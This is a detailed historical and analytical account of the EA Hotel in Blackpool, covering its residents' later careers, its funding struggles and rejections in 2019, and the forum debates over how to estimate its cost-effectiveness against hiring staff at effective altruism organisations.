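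The hotel claimed only that its support had kept RAISE going for another eight months, long enough for the team to learn why funders didn't want it. But the team missed the simpler option of using existing readings instead of writing its own. In 2021 Alfrink added a note about a newer course, Cambridge's AGI Safety Fundamentals, which looked likely to succeed because it took that approach. He was "honestly perplexed" that neither he nor the people around him, who had included a house full of others interested in the same subject, had thought of it.

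### Linda Linsefors

Linda Linsefors had a doctorate in quantum cosmology and had been an intern at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley, California, that does mathematical research on AI safety. After the internship she went home to Sweden to continue her research alone, but found she had little motivation, so she moved to Blackpool to have company.

There she spent more hours studying and wrote two posts for the Alignment Forum, a site for technical AI safety research. She also gave the RAISE team detailed feedback on its course, which was easy because most of them lived in the same house. She said other residents had greatly improved her mental health, and that without this she would not have trusted herself to organise anything. She also tried other work, including a project called Code to Give, which she later said had led nowhere.

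In June 2019 she helped run a rationality workshop at the hotel and enjoyed it. Over the next few months she organised two workshops on AI safety and an "unconference", where the participants decide the programme. The hotel already had bedrooms, meeting space and a cook, which saved her much of the usual work. She estimated that in Sweden she would have worked at about 30% of her rate at the hotel, and that none of these events would have happened.

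The second claim is easier to believe, because the events took place in the building and depended on its kitchen, while the first is a guess about her own motivation. But she had already organised an AI Safety Camp, part of the series of research events that had encouraged Colbourn, so the hotel seems to have brought her back to something she was good at.

In 2020 Linsefors told CEEALAR that AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people enter the field, probably would not have existed without the hotel. In August 2024 she was inviting people to lead projects at the next AI Safety Camp.

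### Hoagy Cunningham and Chris Leong

Hoagy Cunningham graduated from Oxford in politics, philosophy and economics in 2017. He was interested in AI safety but knew nobody in the field and couldn't program well enough to contribute. At the hotel he worked on the RAISE course by day and, in his spare time, on a project to make AI systems that learn by trial and error easier to interpret. He thought that without the hotel he would have had a 60% chance of taking a corporate job in London and a 40% chance of finding something more exciting.

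By October 2019 he was working at the Home Office and trying to move into AI policy, rather than going straight into research. He had also attended MIRI's summer programme, but was 90% confident he could have done so without the hotel. He posts on LessWrong as Hoagy, but wrote there only occasionally until 2022.

Then he joined the MATS fellowship. In 2023 Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, which presented a method for separating the tangled activity inside a language model into parts that people can understand. MATS lists 1,062 citations for the paper, which makes it the most influential work by any resident described here. In 2025 he co-authored a study on auditing language models for hidden objectives.

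Hits-based giving relies on successes like this, but it is hard to say how much credit the hotel deserves. The paper came more than four years after Cunningham's time on the RAISE team, and MATS played a much more direct part in it. The hotel made an earlier, smaller contribution by giving him a start in programming and a network in the field when he might otherwise have gone into an unrelated job. If that kept him from giving up, it was worth far more than a few months' board, but even Cunningham could only guess whether it did.

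Chris Leong's case shows how much such guesses can change. He came from Australia to work on infinite ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes when the amount of good or harm is infinite. He found it much harder than expected and began splitting his time between it and AI safety. His main result was a post on logical counterfactuals, the problem of how to reason about what would follow if a mathematical fact were false. In March 2019 he put the chance that he would have written it without the hotel at 75%. By November, the hotel had told donors that this work might not have got very far without the free time it gave him.

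The two statements leave very different impressions, but both can be true because the work continued after the post. He also benefited more concretely when another resident told him about a job at Triplebyte, where he could work remotely for relatively few hours and spend the rest of his time on research. Otherwise, he expected he would have been an ordinary software developer in Australia. He later became the principal organiser of AI Safety Australia and New Zealand, according to *CEEALAR's Theory of Change*, an appeal in which the hotel cited him and Cunningham among its successes.

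### Residents the lists overlooked

Neither summary of outputs named Rafe Kennedy, a physics and philosophy graduate who had worked at a data science start-up. At the hotel he studied mathematics and used game theory to model AI development. MIRI (2019) announced in its end-of-year appeal that he was joining its research team after working as an independent researcher at the hotel. The announcement is better evidence than the hotel's own reports because it comes from the employer. But MIRI usually found recruits through its own workshops, and it did not say what part the hotel had played in his recruitment.

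Nix Goldowsky-Dill appeared in the hotel's list only for winning a $50 prize for forum comments about campaigns to free hens from cages, an entry that a donor in 2019 would have had no reason to notice. In January 2025 a Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, almost certainly the same person, was working at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and had co-written *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a survey of unsolved problems in understanding how AI systems work internally.

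## 2019: full rooms and no institutional funder

Colbourn had paid for the hotel's first year himself, but his money was running out. In January 2019, with enough money to last until May, the hotel asked other people to take over the funding. It wanted £130,000 to cover the next 18 months, or £300,000 if donors would also pay for expansion into the derelict hotel next door. Only dormitory beds were free until the end of March.

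The lower target works out at about £7,200 a month. The hotel soon needed less than that, because residents contributed more and volunteers took over some of the work, but it raised very little. In late March it warned that it would be about £5,000 a month short from May and would have to start giving residents notice in a month.

About 20 people were living there by then, and the idea was popular on the Effective Altruism Forum. The contrast between this popularity and the hotel's funding puzzled Grue_Slinky, a forum user who had booked a stay and who posted *$100 Prize to Best Argument Against Donating to the EA Hotel* to find out what was wrong. Grue_Slinky suspected that the people most excited about free rent were likely to be future residents, who had little money to give. If so, praise on the forum was a poor guide to how much the hotel could raise.

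### Why donors held back

On 26 March, Griffes (2019) asked the forum *Why is the EA Hotel having trouble fundraising?*, and several answers gave practical reasons. The hotel was not yet a registered charity, so donors got no tax relief, and a few had promised money only if it registered. Colbourn was finding registration slower and more complicated than he had expected because the project was so unusual.

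Some projects get around this with a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that collects donations on their behalf. Colbourn had looked into it but found that a sponsor might be unable to pass the money on until the hotel had non-profit status. In October, the forum user Richard Ngo proposed a donation swap. Someone in a country such as Sweden, where charitable gifts earned no tax relief, would give to the hotel. In exchange, Ngo would give to a charity of that person's choice and claim the relief.

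The hotel also had no history of raising money, which had put off at least one large donor. It started asking for money in January but did not publish what its residents had done until the end of March. An anonymous critic wrote that donors were "buying" results, and that these should have come first. Colbourn replied that the hotel had been full for only a couple of months when it made its first appeal, and that he had hoped hits-based giving and the prospect of a community hub would be enough to persuade donors. Alfrink took the blame for the lack of a clear pitch.

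These obstacles can only be part of the explanation. The hotel had published its results by April, but in October it was again within weeks of running out of money.

### A gift of £3,200

On 31 March Vipul Naik, who ran a website that tracks donations, gave the hotel £3,200 through the crowdfunding site GoFundMe. The donation cost him $4,306. He had never visited the hotel and had no connection with it. The next day he published his reasons for giving.

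He first compared the hotel, which cost about $7,500 per person per year, with the alternatives. He thought it would be very hard to find even a room with bills for that in the San Francisco Bay Area. Living with parents or a spouse could be cheaper, and so could moving to Thailand or Romania. But not everyone has relatives who can support them or would settle quickly in a foreign country, and neither option provides the company of people doing similar work. He concluded that none of the alternatives was clearly better than the hotel for everyone. He was also reassured that Colbourn had risked so much of his own money and that the hotel had filled up within months.

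Naik then calculated that £3,200 would keep the hotel open for 13 days, at about £240 a day. Colbourn replied that costs had fallen, so the gift would cover 20 days at the average daily cost for January to March, or 27 at the rate for March alone. Naik knew that a few extra weeks would achieve little if the hotel then closed. He hoped the managers would use the time to raise more money or change how they charged residents, and that a sizeable gift from an outsider would encourage others. He wanted to give enough to cover more than a week, so that the gift would be worth the trouble, but not so much that he would have to recalculate his savings.

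His argument was weakest on why institutions were holding back. He thought they might fear that a single bad project at the hotel would damage their reputation, a risk that matters much less to a private donor. If so, their caution was no reason for him to hold back too. But he had no statement from any funder to support this, only forum rumours that he said he couldn't vouch for. When one funder gave its reasons in November, they included publicity, but also the quality of the hotel's management, which should matter to any donor.

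Naik also hoped the hotel's funding would improve as it had for REACH, a community centre in Berkeley. REACH had been very short of money until mid-2018, when two well-known writers promoted it and people began to pledge monthly donations. It later received institutional grants. The hotel had no similar turning point in 2019.

### Encouragement from one fund, silence from another

The most encouraging response came in April from Oliver Habryka, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund. With Colbourn's permission, he posted his feedback on the hotel's application under the fund's spring grant report, *Long-Term Future Fund* (2019). He was inclined to support a grant covering the hotel's costs for the next year. He saw the hotel as a safety net that would let people attempt riskier work. He also thought the movement should reward people who act on an idea that others have only talked about, and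 at least repay their expenses if it fails.

However, Habryka thought the hotel was more likely to do harm than most projects he had recommended. He worried about the culture that might develop there, Colbourn's apparent eagerness for press coverage, and who would run the place. He mostly withdrew the complaint about the press after Colbourn explained what had happened. The Economist had gone ahead with its article although Colbourn had asked for more time and a resident had told its reporter "no comment". The Times's reporter had arranged a phone call, but at the time set for the call she turned up at the door with a photographer. Colbourn let her in, hoping to influence the story. He later turned down about 20 other media requests.

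Colbourn largely agreed about management. He didn't want to run the hotel in the long term, and Alfrink, the part-time manager, was leaving in a couple of months. But Colbourn said he couldn't start recruiting a full-time manager while the hotel's funding was so insecure.

Habryka had given an opinion without promising a grant, and the hotel got nothing in the summer round. *August 2019* (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019) reports that the fund paid out $415,697 to 13 recipients in that round. The hotel applied to the next round in October. *Long-Term Future Fund* (Habryka, 2020) lists the 15 successful applicants, who received $471,000 between them. The hotel was not one of them, and the list gives no reasons for rejections.

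Two of those grants, $43,000 to Vojtěch Kovařík and $40,000 to Tegan McCaslin for independent research, together roughly equalled the cost of running the whole hotel for a year. People the fund had consulted or trusted recommended both researchers. To fund the hotel, the fund would have had to trust the managers' judgement of about 20 residents. Habryka also told a commenter that organisations with two to six employees were often too small for Open Philanthropy and similar funders to bother with. He was willing to support such groups for longer periods, but had found hardly any that excited him.

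The hotel considered the EA Meta Fund a more natural source of money, because it supports projects that help other projects. The fund rejected the hotel in March 2019. In July it also rejected a proposal for a second Blackpool hotel to host workshops and retreats. It gave no feedback either time, although the hotel had asked for some after the first rejection.

The hotel disclosed both rejections in comments on the announcement of the fund's November grants (Ding, Foster and colleagues, 2019). The committee member who had decided against giving feedback replied that good advice took more time than the fund could spare, and guessed that about a fifth of applicants received any. The reply did not explain why the fund had rejected the hotel.

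One possible reason is that the hotel was new. In *EA Meta Fund AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, a manager doubted that making many early-stage grants was the best use of the fund, and hoped that EA Grants, the Centre for Effective Altruism's programme, would make them instead. But Ding and colleagues focused the Meta Fund's November round, which distributed $330,000 to four recipients, on young organisations. The hotel had not applied directly to the Meta Fund, but had ticked a box asking the Long-Term Future Fund to forward its application.

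### The building next door

Habryka's feedback had made Colbourn optimistic about future funding. Between that exchange and late October, the building next door came up for auction, and he bought it for £47,000 of his own money. In January the hotel had expected to pay £50,000 to £55,000, plus about £20,000 for initial repairs, to make room for another 15 people.

The forum user Gregory Lewis objected to the purchase on 26 October, the day after the hotel announced that it was nearly out of money. Lewis thought it was a bad time to invest in property, with low reserves and uncertain funding. The purchase didn't provide any extra rooms, because more money had to be spent on the building before anyone could live in it.

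Colbourn replied that he had not spent any of the hotel's money. He thought the building was a reasonable investment even if the hotel failed, because Blackpool property might rise in value over the next five to ten years. He said the timing wasn't ideal, but the auction might have been his only chance to expand by knocking through the wall and sharing one kitchen. He admitted that giving the money to the hotel might have done more good, and that he had probably been too optimistic about its prospects.

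His reply addresses any suspicion that he had misused donations, but not the question of timing. At the hotel's autumn costs, £47,000 would have kept it open for about nine months. He had also told a commenter on the January appeal that the two budgets were hard to separate, because he was more likely to spend his own money on the building next door than on running costs. Habryka's feedback was a poor reason to buy the building, because he had been much less certain about paying for it than about covering another year.

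### Out of money in October

By 16 October the hotel had less than two months' money left. It had planned to wait to appeal for donations until December, when many people make their yearly gifts, but on 25 October it launched an emergency appeal, *EA Hotel Fundraiser 5* (CEEALAR, 2019). Colbourn expected he would soon have to tell residents to pay rent or leave from 1 December. He feared a "death spiral", in which each departure would raise the cost per person for those who stayed and drive more of them out.

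Lewis also asked how a hotel with fairly steady costs could have failed to foresee this. It had estimated its spending at £5,000 a month but had spent about £5,700 a month over the previous five months. Colbourn had not updated the fundraising page, and admitted that he had considered paying the difference himself to hide the mistake. Most of the gap turned out to be money residents owed. After they paid about £4,000 in arrears, the hotel revised its cost figure to about £5,100 a month, close to the original estimate.

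Three people gave about $1,000 each in the first few days of the appeal, and by 5 November donations had reached about £9,500. Together with the arrears, this was enough to keep the hotel running until the beginning of February 2020. Colbourn was reluctant to put in more himself because he would have had to give up his financial independence. The hotel also offered donors the right to name a room for £500 a month, and offered a seat on its board to a major donor. In the longer term, it hoped that former residents would donate enough to support it within two to five years.

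By early November, more than 50 people besides Colbourn had given about £36,000, according to *EA Hotel Fundraiser 5*. This was just over a quarter of the £130,000 target, and an average of less than £720 each. One commenter had found only 18 donations on Naik's website, worth less than $10,000, and took this as a sign of weak support, but the site was slow to update and listed only public gifts. The commenter claimed to be able to fund the hotel for more than a year, but refused to do so without a clear estimate of the good it did. Colbourn had put off publishing one and said nobody else had asked for it.

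Colbourn still provided most of the money. *EA Hotel Fundraiser 6* gave the cost of hosting residents up to the end of October as £110,400. Residents had paid only about £17,900 of that. Even if the hotel had already spent all the money from other donors, Colbourn must have covered at least £56,000, on top of buying both buildings.

### The answer from EA Grants

The hotel had been waiting for a decision from EA Grants since at least March. That month sideawayfromthewind, an anonymous forum user, passed on three rumours about the delay, none from a named source. The first was that the Centre for Effective Altruism had been short of staff, and the second was that it wanted to review the hotel and see changes in how it operated. The third was that it was stalling to avoid bad publicity or a dilution of the movement's culture. The user thought the third unlikely, because a new name and stricter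 screening of guests could reduce both risks.

Nicole Ross, who evaluated applications for EA Grants, announced the decision on 7 November. The programme did not usually explain its refusals in public, but Colbourn had encouraged her to do so. She was not excited about funding the hotel's general costs, and listed concerns about its management, including its choice of residents and projects. She also mentioned possible problems among people living together and the handling of a staffing issue and past publicity. She said she would still help the hotel find an excellent manager, and would consider contributing to the manager's salary if the hotel found its general funding elsewhere. Her reasons fit the rumour about operational changes, and publicity had also played a part, but she said nothing to suggest a deliberate delay.

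Colbourn thought the point about publicity was unfair because nobody had told him what he should have done differently. The only thing he could think of was taking down a flip-chart sheet before the Times reporter came in. Julia Wise, also of the Centre, answered that she had given him feedback on media preparation the week before. Colbourn explained that he had missed a meeting with a communications adviser in London in 2018 because the email arranging it arrived while he was driving there.

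They also disagreed about the staffing issue, but neither of them described it, so outsiders can't judge who was right. Colbourn believed he had dealt with it, and wished the Centre had told him that funding depended on it. Wise said she had raised it repeatedly, but didn't think funders should give ultimatums about an applicant's staff. The next day she added that she didn't think anything had gone badly wrong at the hotel. She wrote that most projects don't get EA Grants, and that she had no objection to other donors supporting this one.

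Ross's offer to help pay for a manager was hard to use. She had refused general funding partly because of the hotel's management, but she would consider paying towards a better manager only if the hotel already had general funding. The hotel didn't want to start recruiting until it had six months' running costs. On 20 December Ross was still waiting to hear whether it had enough money to go ahead. By the time the hotel began recruiting, in August 2020, EA Grants was winding down and could no longer help with the salary.

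## 2019: the argument over cost-effectiveness

Colbourn published the resident survey in February 2019 partly because the estimate he had meant to give donors, of the hotel's expected value, was taking longer than planned. The EA Hotel released the first half of the estimate on 11 March, in *EA Hotel Fundraiser 3*. Toon Alfrink, who devised the method and drafted the post, tried to compare the good a donation would do at the hotel with the good the same donation would do at another EA organisation. He did not try to count lives saved or years of healthy life, because residents' projects were as varied as the EA movement itself.

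### Comparing a resident with a new employee

Alfrink assumed that the other organisation was short of money and would spend the donation on staff. He therefore compared residents with "marginal hires", the extra employees an organisation could afford only because of the gift. Both groups would have done some good anyway, so he subtracted that from each side. In words, his formula was:

Relative value of the hotel = (cost of a hire ÷ cost of a resident) × (value of a resident's work at the hotel − value of what they would have done otherwise) ÷ (value of a hire's work in the job − value of what they would have done otherwise)

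A ratio above 1 favours the hotel. If a hire costs ten times as much as a resident but adds only five times as much value, the ratio is 2, and a donation to the hotel does twice as much good as one that funds the hire.

Alfrink then split the value of anyone's work into three factors:

Value of work = W × P × log(S)

W is the quality of the project and of the person's judgement. P is the number of productive hours they work each week. S is the size of their professional network, which Alfrink defined as the people who know roughly what the person works on and whose work the person knows. The logarithm makes each new contact worth less than the one before, because nobody has time to follow up every opportunity. For residents who were still studying, he reduced W by 10% or 20% for each year until they could start useful work. At 10%, a two-year wait reduces W to 81% of its original value.

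The formula needs all three factors for four situations, and the residents could answer for only two of them.

| | Resident at the hotel | Same resident otherwise | Hire in the job | Same hire otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality (W) | The managers' guess for each resident | A guess of about five-sixths of the hotel figure | Left to the donor | No estimate |
| Productive hours (P) | 40 a week, from the survey | The hotel figure divided by 2.2, from the survey | No estimate | A guess that they would be the same |
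| Network (S) | From the survey | 20.6 people fewer, from the survey | No estimate | A guess of anything from 1 to over 50 people fewer |
| Cost per year | Under £6,000 | | No estimate | |

Even the survey figures are hard to interpret. Residents estimated that they did 40 productive hours a week at the hotel and would have done 29 elsewhere, which makes them about 1.4 times as productive. But the 15 who would have been doing the same work anyway also estimated that the hotel let them do 2.2 times as much of it. Both estimates could be right if the 29 hours included about 11 hours at a part-time job, leaving 18 for the project (40 divided by 2.2). However, Alfrink described the 29 hours simply as work from home. He used the 2.2 figure but warned that it didn't fit his model well, since some residents had compared the hotel with paying their own way and others had allowed for a change of project.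 CEEALAR's 2025 appeal reported a similar figure for later residents, a 106% increase in productivity, or slightly more than double.

The five-sixths figure contains a small mistake. Alfrink assumed that the 15 would have worked on projects of the same quality elsewhere. He thought three others would have taken ordinary jobs, worth a tenth as much as their work at the hotel. Another would have looked for opportunities in the movement, which he valued at half as much. The last would have done promising research on making AI more capable, which he counted as doing as much harm as their hotel work did good. These values average 0.74, not 0.83. The error made the hotel look slightly worse, and nobody seems to have checked the sum. Colbourn's summary in February had listed only four people who would have done something else, none of them in AI capabilities.

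The network factor fails for the people the hotel was most meant to help. The average resident had gained 20.6 contacts, about as many as there were people in the house. To find the value of a resident's network without the hotel, Alfrink subtracted 20.6 from their number of contacts and took the logarithm. For someone who arrived knowing nobody, the result can be zero or less, which has no logarithm. If exactly one contact remains, the logarithm is zero, so the formula gives all of that person's work a value of zero.

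But these faults matter much less than the first row of the table, the quality of a resident's project relative to a hire's. Alfrink called this perhaps the crux of the whole calculation and found it "nearly impossible" to estimate formally. He asked donors to estimate it themselves by imagining the two people working in similar offices and comparing their impact, but he told them to divide the hire's impact by the resident's, which inverts the ratio. A donor who thought residents' projects were half as good as a hire's and followed his steps would have entered 2 instead of 0.5, making the hotel look four times as good.

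To complete the calculation with rough assumptions, suppose that a hire costs £60,000 a year, works the same hours as a resident and also knows 100 people. By Alfrink's figures, the resident would have produced about 36% as much value elsewhere, so the hotel is responsible for the other 64%. If the hire would otherwise have done nothing useful, the hotel's relative value is 6.4 times the quality ratio, and the hotel is the better choice when residents' projects are at least 16% as good as a hire's. Alfrink was sure only that the quality ratio lay between 0.01 and 100, which puts the hotel's relative value between 0.06 and 640.

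In Part 2, Alfrink planned to give each factor a plausible range and run a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with values drawn at random from those ranges. He said in advance that he aimed to show the hotel was the better choice under a wide range of assumptions. The simulation would have combined the uncertainties but could not have reduced the most important one, because the hotel had no data on hires and no independent assessment of its residents' projects.

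Readers struggled with the post. One with a mathematics degree asked for a non-technical summary, and another got lost at the second formula. An employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism pointed out that hours differ enormously in value, since some of their own had been life-changing while others had gone on editing Facebook posts. The hotel replied that W could cover this, but that would have made the estimate depend even more on its least certain factor. In another discussion, a critic called the post "essentially incoherent as a pitch". Alfrink said it had been hubristic to think he could build such a method from scratch.

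### One hire or ten residents

Later in March, Grue_Slinky started the prize thread with a much simpler version of the same comparison. A resident cost about £6,000 a year. Grue_Slinky supposed that an employee of an EA organisation cost £60,000, but admitted making that figure up. The question was whether a donor with £60,000 should pay for one researcher who had passed an organisation's hiring process or ten who hadn't.

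If each of the ten residents has a 10% chance of being as good as the hire, on average one of them will be. If the chance is higher than that, the donor should choose the residents, even if the rest achieve nothing, provided they do no harm. Grue_Slinky thought the chance was probably high enough, because jobs at EA organisations had become so hard to get that many capable people must have missed out, and not all of them were suited to a doctorate. But these people were hard to identify, so a funder who wanted to help them would also have to pay for a larger number of less capable people who looked much the same.

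The 10% threshold is too low because it is based on all the work a resident does in a year, including work they would have done without the hotel. A resident who would otherwise have worked at 1/2.2 of the speed would have done 45% of the work anyway, so the hotel adds only 55% of a year's work, which raises the threshold to about 18%. If the resident is also two years away from useful work, discounting that work by 10% a year raises the threshold to about 23%.

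The hire might also have done good work without the donation, so a similar correction applies. If the hire would have achieved half as much elsewhere, the £60,000 buys only half a year of additional work, and every threshold halves.

| What the resident would have done otherwise | Hire would have done nothing useful | Hire would have done half as much good | Hire would have done 80% as much good |
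|---|---|---|---|
| None of the work | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| The same work at 1/2.2 of the speed | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| The same, with a two-year delay before useful work | 23% | 11% | 5% |
| The same work for 29 hours a week instead of 40 | 36% | 18% | 7% |

The hire's alternatives therefore matter as much as the resident's, and the hotel had no information about them. People who win very competitive jobs usually have other good options, which helps the hotel's case. Alfrink thought they would work just as hard on another project, though perhaps a less valuable one.

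The 18% figure also depends on how widely the residents' answers varied, which the hotel did not publish. Suppose one resident works 1.2 times as fast at the hotel and another 3.2 times as fast. Their average is 2.2, which implies that the hotel accounts for 55% of their work. But without the hotel they would have done 83% and 31% of their work, so it accounts for an average of only 43%. That alone would raise the threshold from 18% to 23%. However, four of the 19 residents would not have been doing the same work at all without the hotel, so it accounts for more of their work, which would lower the threshold.

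The survey gives a crude indication of how many residents were as good as a hire. Seven of the 19 worked for an EA organisation, but they were paying some or all of their costs, so a donor would mainly be supporting the other 12. Three of those 12 (25%) had previously had a job at an EA organisation or a grant from one. That share is above the first three thresholds in the left-hand column and below the fourth. The sample is so small that one fewer person would reduce the share to 17%, and a past grant doesn't prove that someone is as capable as a new employee. Still, this is more evidence than the hotel offered in its own defence, and it suggests that the comparison was close enough for a reasonable donor to decide either way.

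If some of the unsuccessful residents do damage, and the average loss across all of them equals 5% of a hire's work, the original 10% threshold rises to 14%. Grue_Slinky expected the hotel to reduce this risk, arguing that even a very able person working alone will fail to foresee some dangers, while a less able person surrounded by others in the movement only has to understand a danger when somebody points it out. vollmer, who had warned about harmful projects in 2018, replied that people often ignore criticism because they have already invested too much in a project or want to save face. After looking through the list of residents, vollmer thought some of their projects might carry a high risk of harm and others had a lot of promise, but was unsure how these balanced out.

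### The winning argument

Grue_Slinky promised the $100 to whoever posted the argument with the most votes after a week. Peter McCluskey won with 33 votes; the runners-up tied on 21. As a start-up investor, McCluskey had begun by backing anyone with a good idea, which worked poorly, and had since learned to look for unusually competent founders. He expected the best 5% of new charities to be more than ten times as valuable as the average, and thought one well-vetted researcher was probably a better use of money than ten people chosen at random.

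By his figure, the two options are almost exactly equal in value. If the hire is from the top 5% and the residents are average, ten residents are worth slightly less than one hire. After allowing for the work that residents would have done anyway, the hire is nearly twice as valuable. But if the hire would have done half as much good elsewhere, the residents are worth slightly more. McCluskey's argument is therefore strongest when an outstanding person can't work without the donation, and he thought the movement's best-known thinkers were not short of funding.

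One commenter answered that experts are bad at picking the best research, and that some reformers want to award science grants by lottery. Another compared the hotel to Y Combinator, which makes small investments in many start-ups. McCluskey replied that science funding suffered mainly from bad incentives, and that Y Combinator rejected many plausible start-ups. He had made speculative donations himself. He had given to the ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey from 2003, when de Grey had almost no relevant credentials, and to the Center for Applied Rationality when its record was still weak. In both cases he had met or heard the person in charge and been impressed.

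A third commenter offered a better defence of the hotel, arguing that it finds talent differently from Y Combinator. Y Combinator attracts many applicants and takes the most impressive, while a cheap house can admit less obvious candidates and see how they do. That only works if somebody acts on the results, by asking weak residents to leave and helping strong ones find larger grants.

McCluskey had not examined the residents' work, but he had noticed "a bunch of little hints" that a close look at the hotel's managers would not be worth his time. One was their emphasis on low rent. The people whose judgement he most respected seemed to regard rent as a minor issue. An employee of Founders Pledge, a London charity, replied that rents there greatly affected the staff's lives. This was a poor hint, because people with established careers are the least likely to worry about rent, and the hotel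 was meant for everyone else. But McCluskey's main objection still holds. The hotel needed to show that its residents were better than a random selection, and in March 2019 it could offer little beyond short biographies and its managers' confidence. Colbourn suggested, also without evidence, that the first residents might even be unusually good, like the songs on a band's debut album, because capable people had been waiting for such a place to open.

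### Could residents pay for themselves?

A commenter called Brendon posted several arguments, without necessarily endorsing them. The most important was that if 15 of the 19 people in the hotel's survey would have been doing the same work anyway, perhaps they didn't need donors at all. Some could live with parents or friends, and others could find cheap rooms. Brendon had heard of one in a large shared house in Berkeley for $500 a month, and thought someone living there might need to spend only a quarter of their time on paid work. In that case the hotel would make them 1.33 times as productive rather than 2.2 times, and Grue_Slinky's threshold would rise to 40%.

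Brendon also calculated that 13 weeks of full-time work at $15 an hour would pay for a year in Blackpool. Free accommodation therefore saves a resident who can get such a job at most 13 weeks of work a year. The company and housekeeping may be worth more, but that resident could pay cost price for both.

The hotel's managers replied that people who support themselves work more slowly or use up their savings faster. They already asked anyone with a salary, or with more than two years' living costs saved, to pay cost price. They had also offered to fund people who lived just as cheaply elsewhere, though nobody had accepted. The policy was sensible, but the two-year limit was generous. A resident with 18 months of savings could stay free, and the donation would then mostly protect those savings, which helps the movement only if the resident later spends them on similar work.

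Brendon wanted residents who couldn't pay to include the hotel's fees in a grant application, so that professional grantmakers would judge their projects. The managers replied that this would still require a hotel, which probably would never have opened if it had charged everybody from the start. That is a good reason for donors to cover the early losses, but it doesn't justify a permanent subsidy for people with other options. Brendon's objection supports charging some residents more, but not closing the hotel, because his proposal depends on the building and the community still being there.

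Brendon also suggested following up with rejected applicants to see what they did instead. That would have given the hotel the comparison group it lacked and more useful evidence than any simulation.

### Choosing whom to fund

Other potential donors disliked paying for a whole house of strangers. One said the decision depended almost entirely on who was there and what they were doing, and that the biographies gave far too little information. Aaron Gertler, who worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism, argued that a donor with $10,000 could pick the best-sounding project from the hotel's list and give the money directly to the person behind it, who would almost by definition be a better choice than the average resident. He also compared the hotel with Giving Games, events where people learn about charities and decide which should receive a small donation. The same $10,000 would pay for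 about 1.3 years of one person's stay at the hotel or for events that introduced several hundred people to the movement. He could imagine at least half of the donors interested in such projects preferring the events.

Colbourn answered that giving to the hotel was like investing in a venture capital firm, while choosing a resident to fund was like investing in a single start-up, which takes much more work. Donors could also pay a particular resident's costs, but they could browse a list of people to support only because the hotel had brought those people together.

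His last point exposes a problem with Gertler's suggestion. If every donor gave cash to a favourite resident and none supported the hotel, the list would disappear. But a donor could avoid this by giving a resident enough to pay the hotel cost price. The hotel could then spend its general funds on somebody else, so sponsoring one person would partly pay for another whom the donor might not have chosen. Direct sponsorship is still better for anyone who knows a resident's work well. For everyone else, the choice depends on whether the hotel's managers select people better than the donor could, and one commenter complained that the managers had given no evidence that they did. Colbourn replied that most managers of the movement's grant funds had learned by making their own donations over many years, as he had.

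The criticism led to a change in admissions. Following suggestions from vollmer, Colbourn was designing a scale from −5 to +5 for rating projects, on which +1 meant as much good as giving the money to GiveDirectly. Two groups, one made up of the trustees and manager and the other of outside advisers, would score each project anonymously, discuss their scores and vote again. They would take special care over any project that someone had rated −1 or below. A resident whose project fell short of +1 would have three months to improve it or change direction. The hotel's later admissions rule came from this plan. The plan gave donors a reason to expect some selection, but its standard was much easier to meet than Alfrink's comparison with a new employee. A donor choosing between the hotel and an EA organisation still needed to know how far above +1 the average project was.

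### A smaller experiment

One of the hotel's monthly donors thought an ordinary group house would have been a cheaper way to test the idea. The donor also worried that the hotel was testing the wrong version, because it admitted almost anyone. If the hotel failed, funders might refuse to pay for a more selective one, and nobody would find out whether that worked.

Colbourn replied that four separate houses would not have created the same community as 20 people under one roof, and that donors had so far spent only about £60,000. This figure must include his own money, since it roughly matches what the hotel had spent on residents by then, minus what they had paid. He had argued in February that much of the hotel's value came from testing whether such places could work, and that if it closed, several years might pass before anyone tried again.

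An earlier critic, whom Grue_Slinky quoted in the prize thread, was less impressed by this argument. The critic didn't blame an eight-month-old project for having few results, but saw nothing to suggest that it would do better than most ambitious ideas in the movement. The critic looked for signs that people had exceptional ability rather than exceptional commitment, and doubted that the movement should spend a six-figure sum (the hotel was asking for £130,000) to find out who was right.

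By March 2019 the hotel could no longer start smaller, so the objection gave new donors little reason to withhold money. Each of the next few months would cost about £5,000 and produce some work even if the hotel later closed. But donors who hoped to keep it open long enough to show its value, or to inspire copies elsewhere, had to believe that others would give too. Colbourn considered something like Kickstarter, where people pay only if the total reaches a target, but thought it might be unnecessary because a few donors willing to give thousands had recently shown interest.

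The objection is stronger as a criticism of the hotel's research design. More residents and more time produce more information only if someone collects data that allow a comparison. Donors could have learned more from ten people in a group house, compared with ten similar applicants, than from 20 people in Blackpool with no comparison group.

### Damage to the movement's reputation

A member of the hotel's staff gave what they considered the best reason to be lukewarm about the hotel. They drew on an article about neoliberalism, whose advocates had set out to win over academics first and had then changed the politics of much of the world. Academics care about prestige, so on this view effective altruism's success depends more on the average quality of its organisations than on the total amount of good work. The hotel could add many useful projects and still lower that average.

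A calculation like Alfrink's can't capture this harm, because it falls on other organisations. The objection is also the most speculative of those raised. It requires academics to notice the hotel, judge the movement by it and have enough influence for their judgement to matter. The person who raised it acknowledged that ideas may instead spread upwards from the public. One commenter thought that removing "EA" from the hotel's name would solve most of the problem, and another suggested going back to the name Athena Hotel. The managers renamed it in January 2020 but kept "EA" in the name.

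### The missing second half

Brendon's last argument was that nobody should donate until the hotel reported its impact better. He found testimonials hard to evaluate and the March model hard to follow. The hotel's managers replied that the mathematics wasn't really complicated, and that people often need to adjust or discard a model if its answer is far from their intuitive estimate. That is reasonable advice for checking one's own thinking, but it gives a sceptic no reason to change their mind, because a sceptic's intuition will lead to a different model.

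When the hotel made its emergency appeal in October, seven months after Part 1, it had published a list of outputs but still no overall estimate of its cost-effectiveness. Open_Thinker, the commenter who could have paid the hotel's costs for more than a year, argued with Colbourn at length in the comments on the appeal. Colbourn suggested that Open_Thinker put their own numbers into the March formulas. Open_Thinker replied that most venture capitalists would not accept a pitch with unfinished calculations and instructions to complete them. They wanted the hotel to set a target in advance, even a rough range, so that it could measure its progress. From what they had seen, residents mostly took online courses and wrote forum posts, which Open_Thinker valued at about zero.

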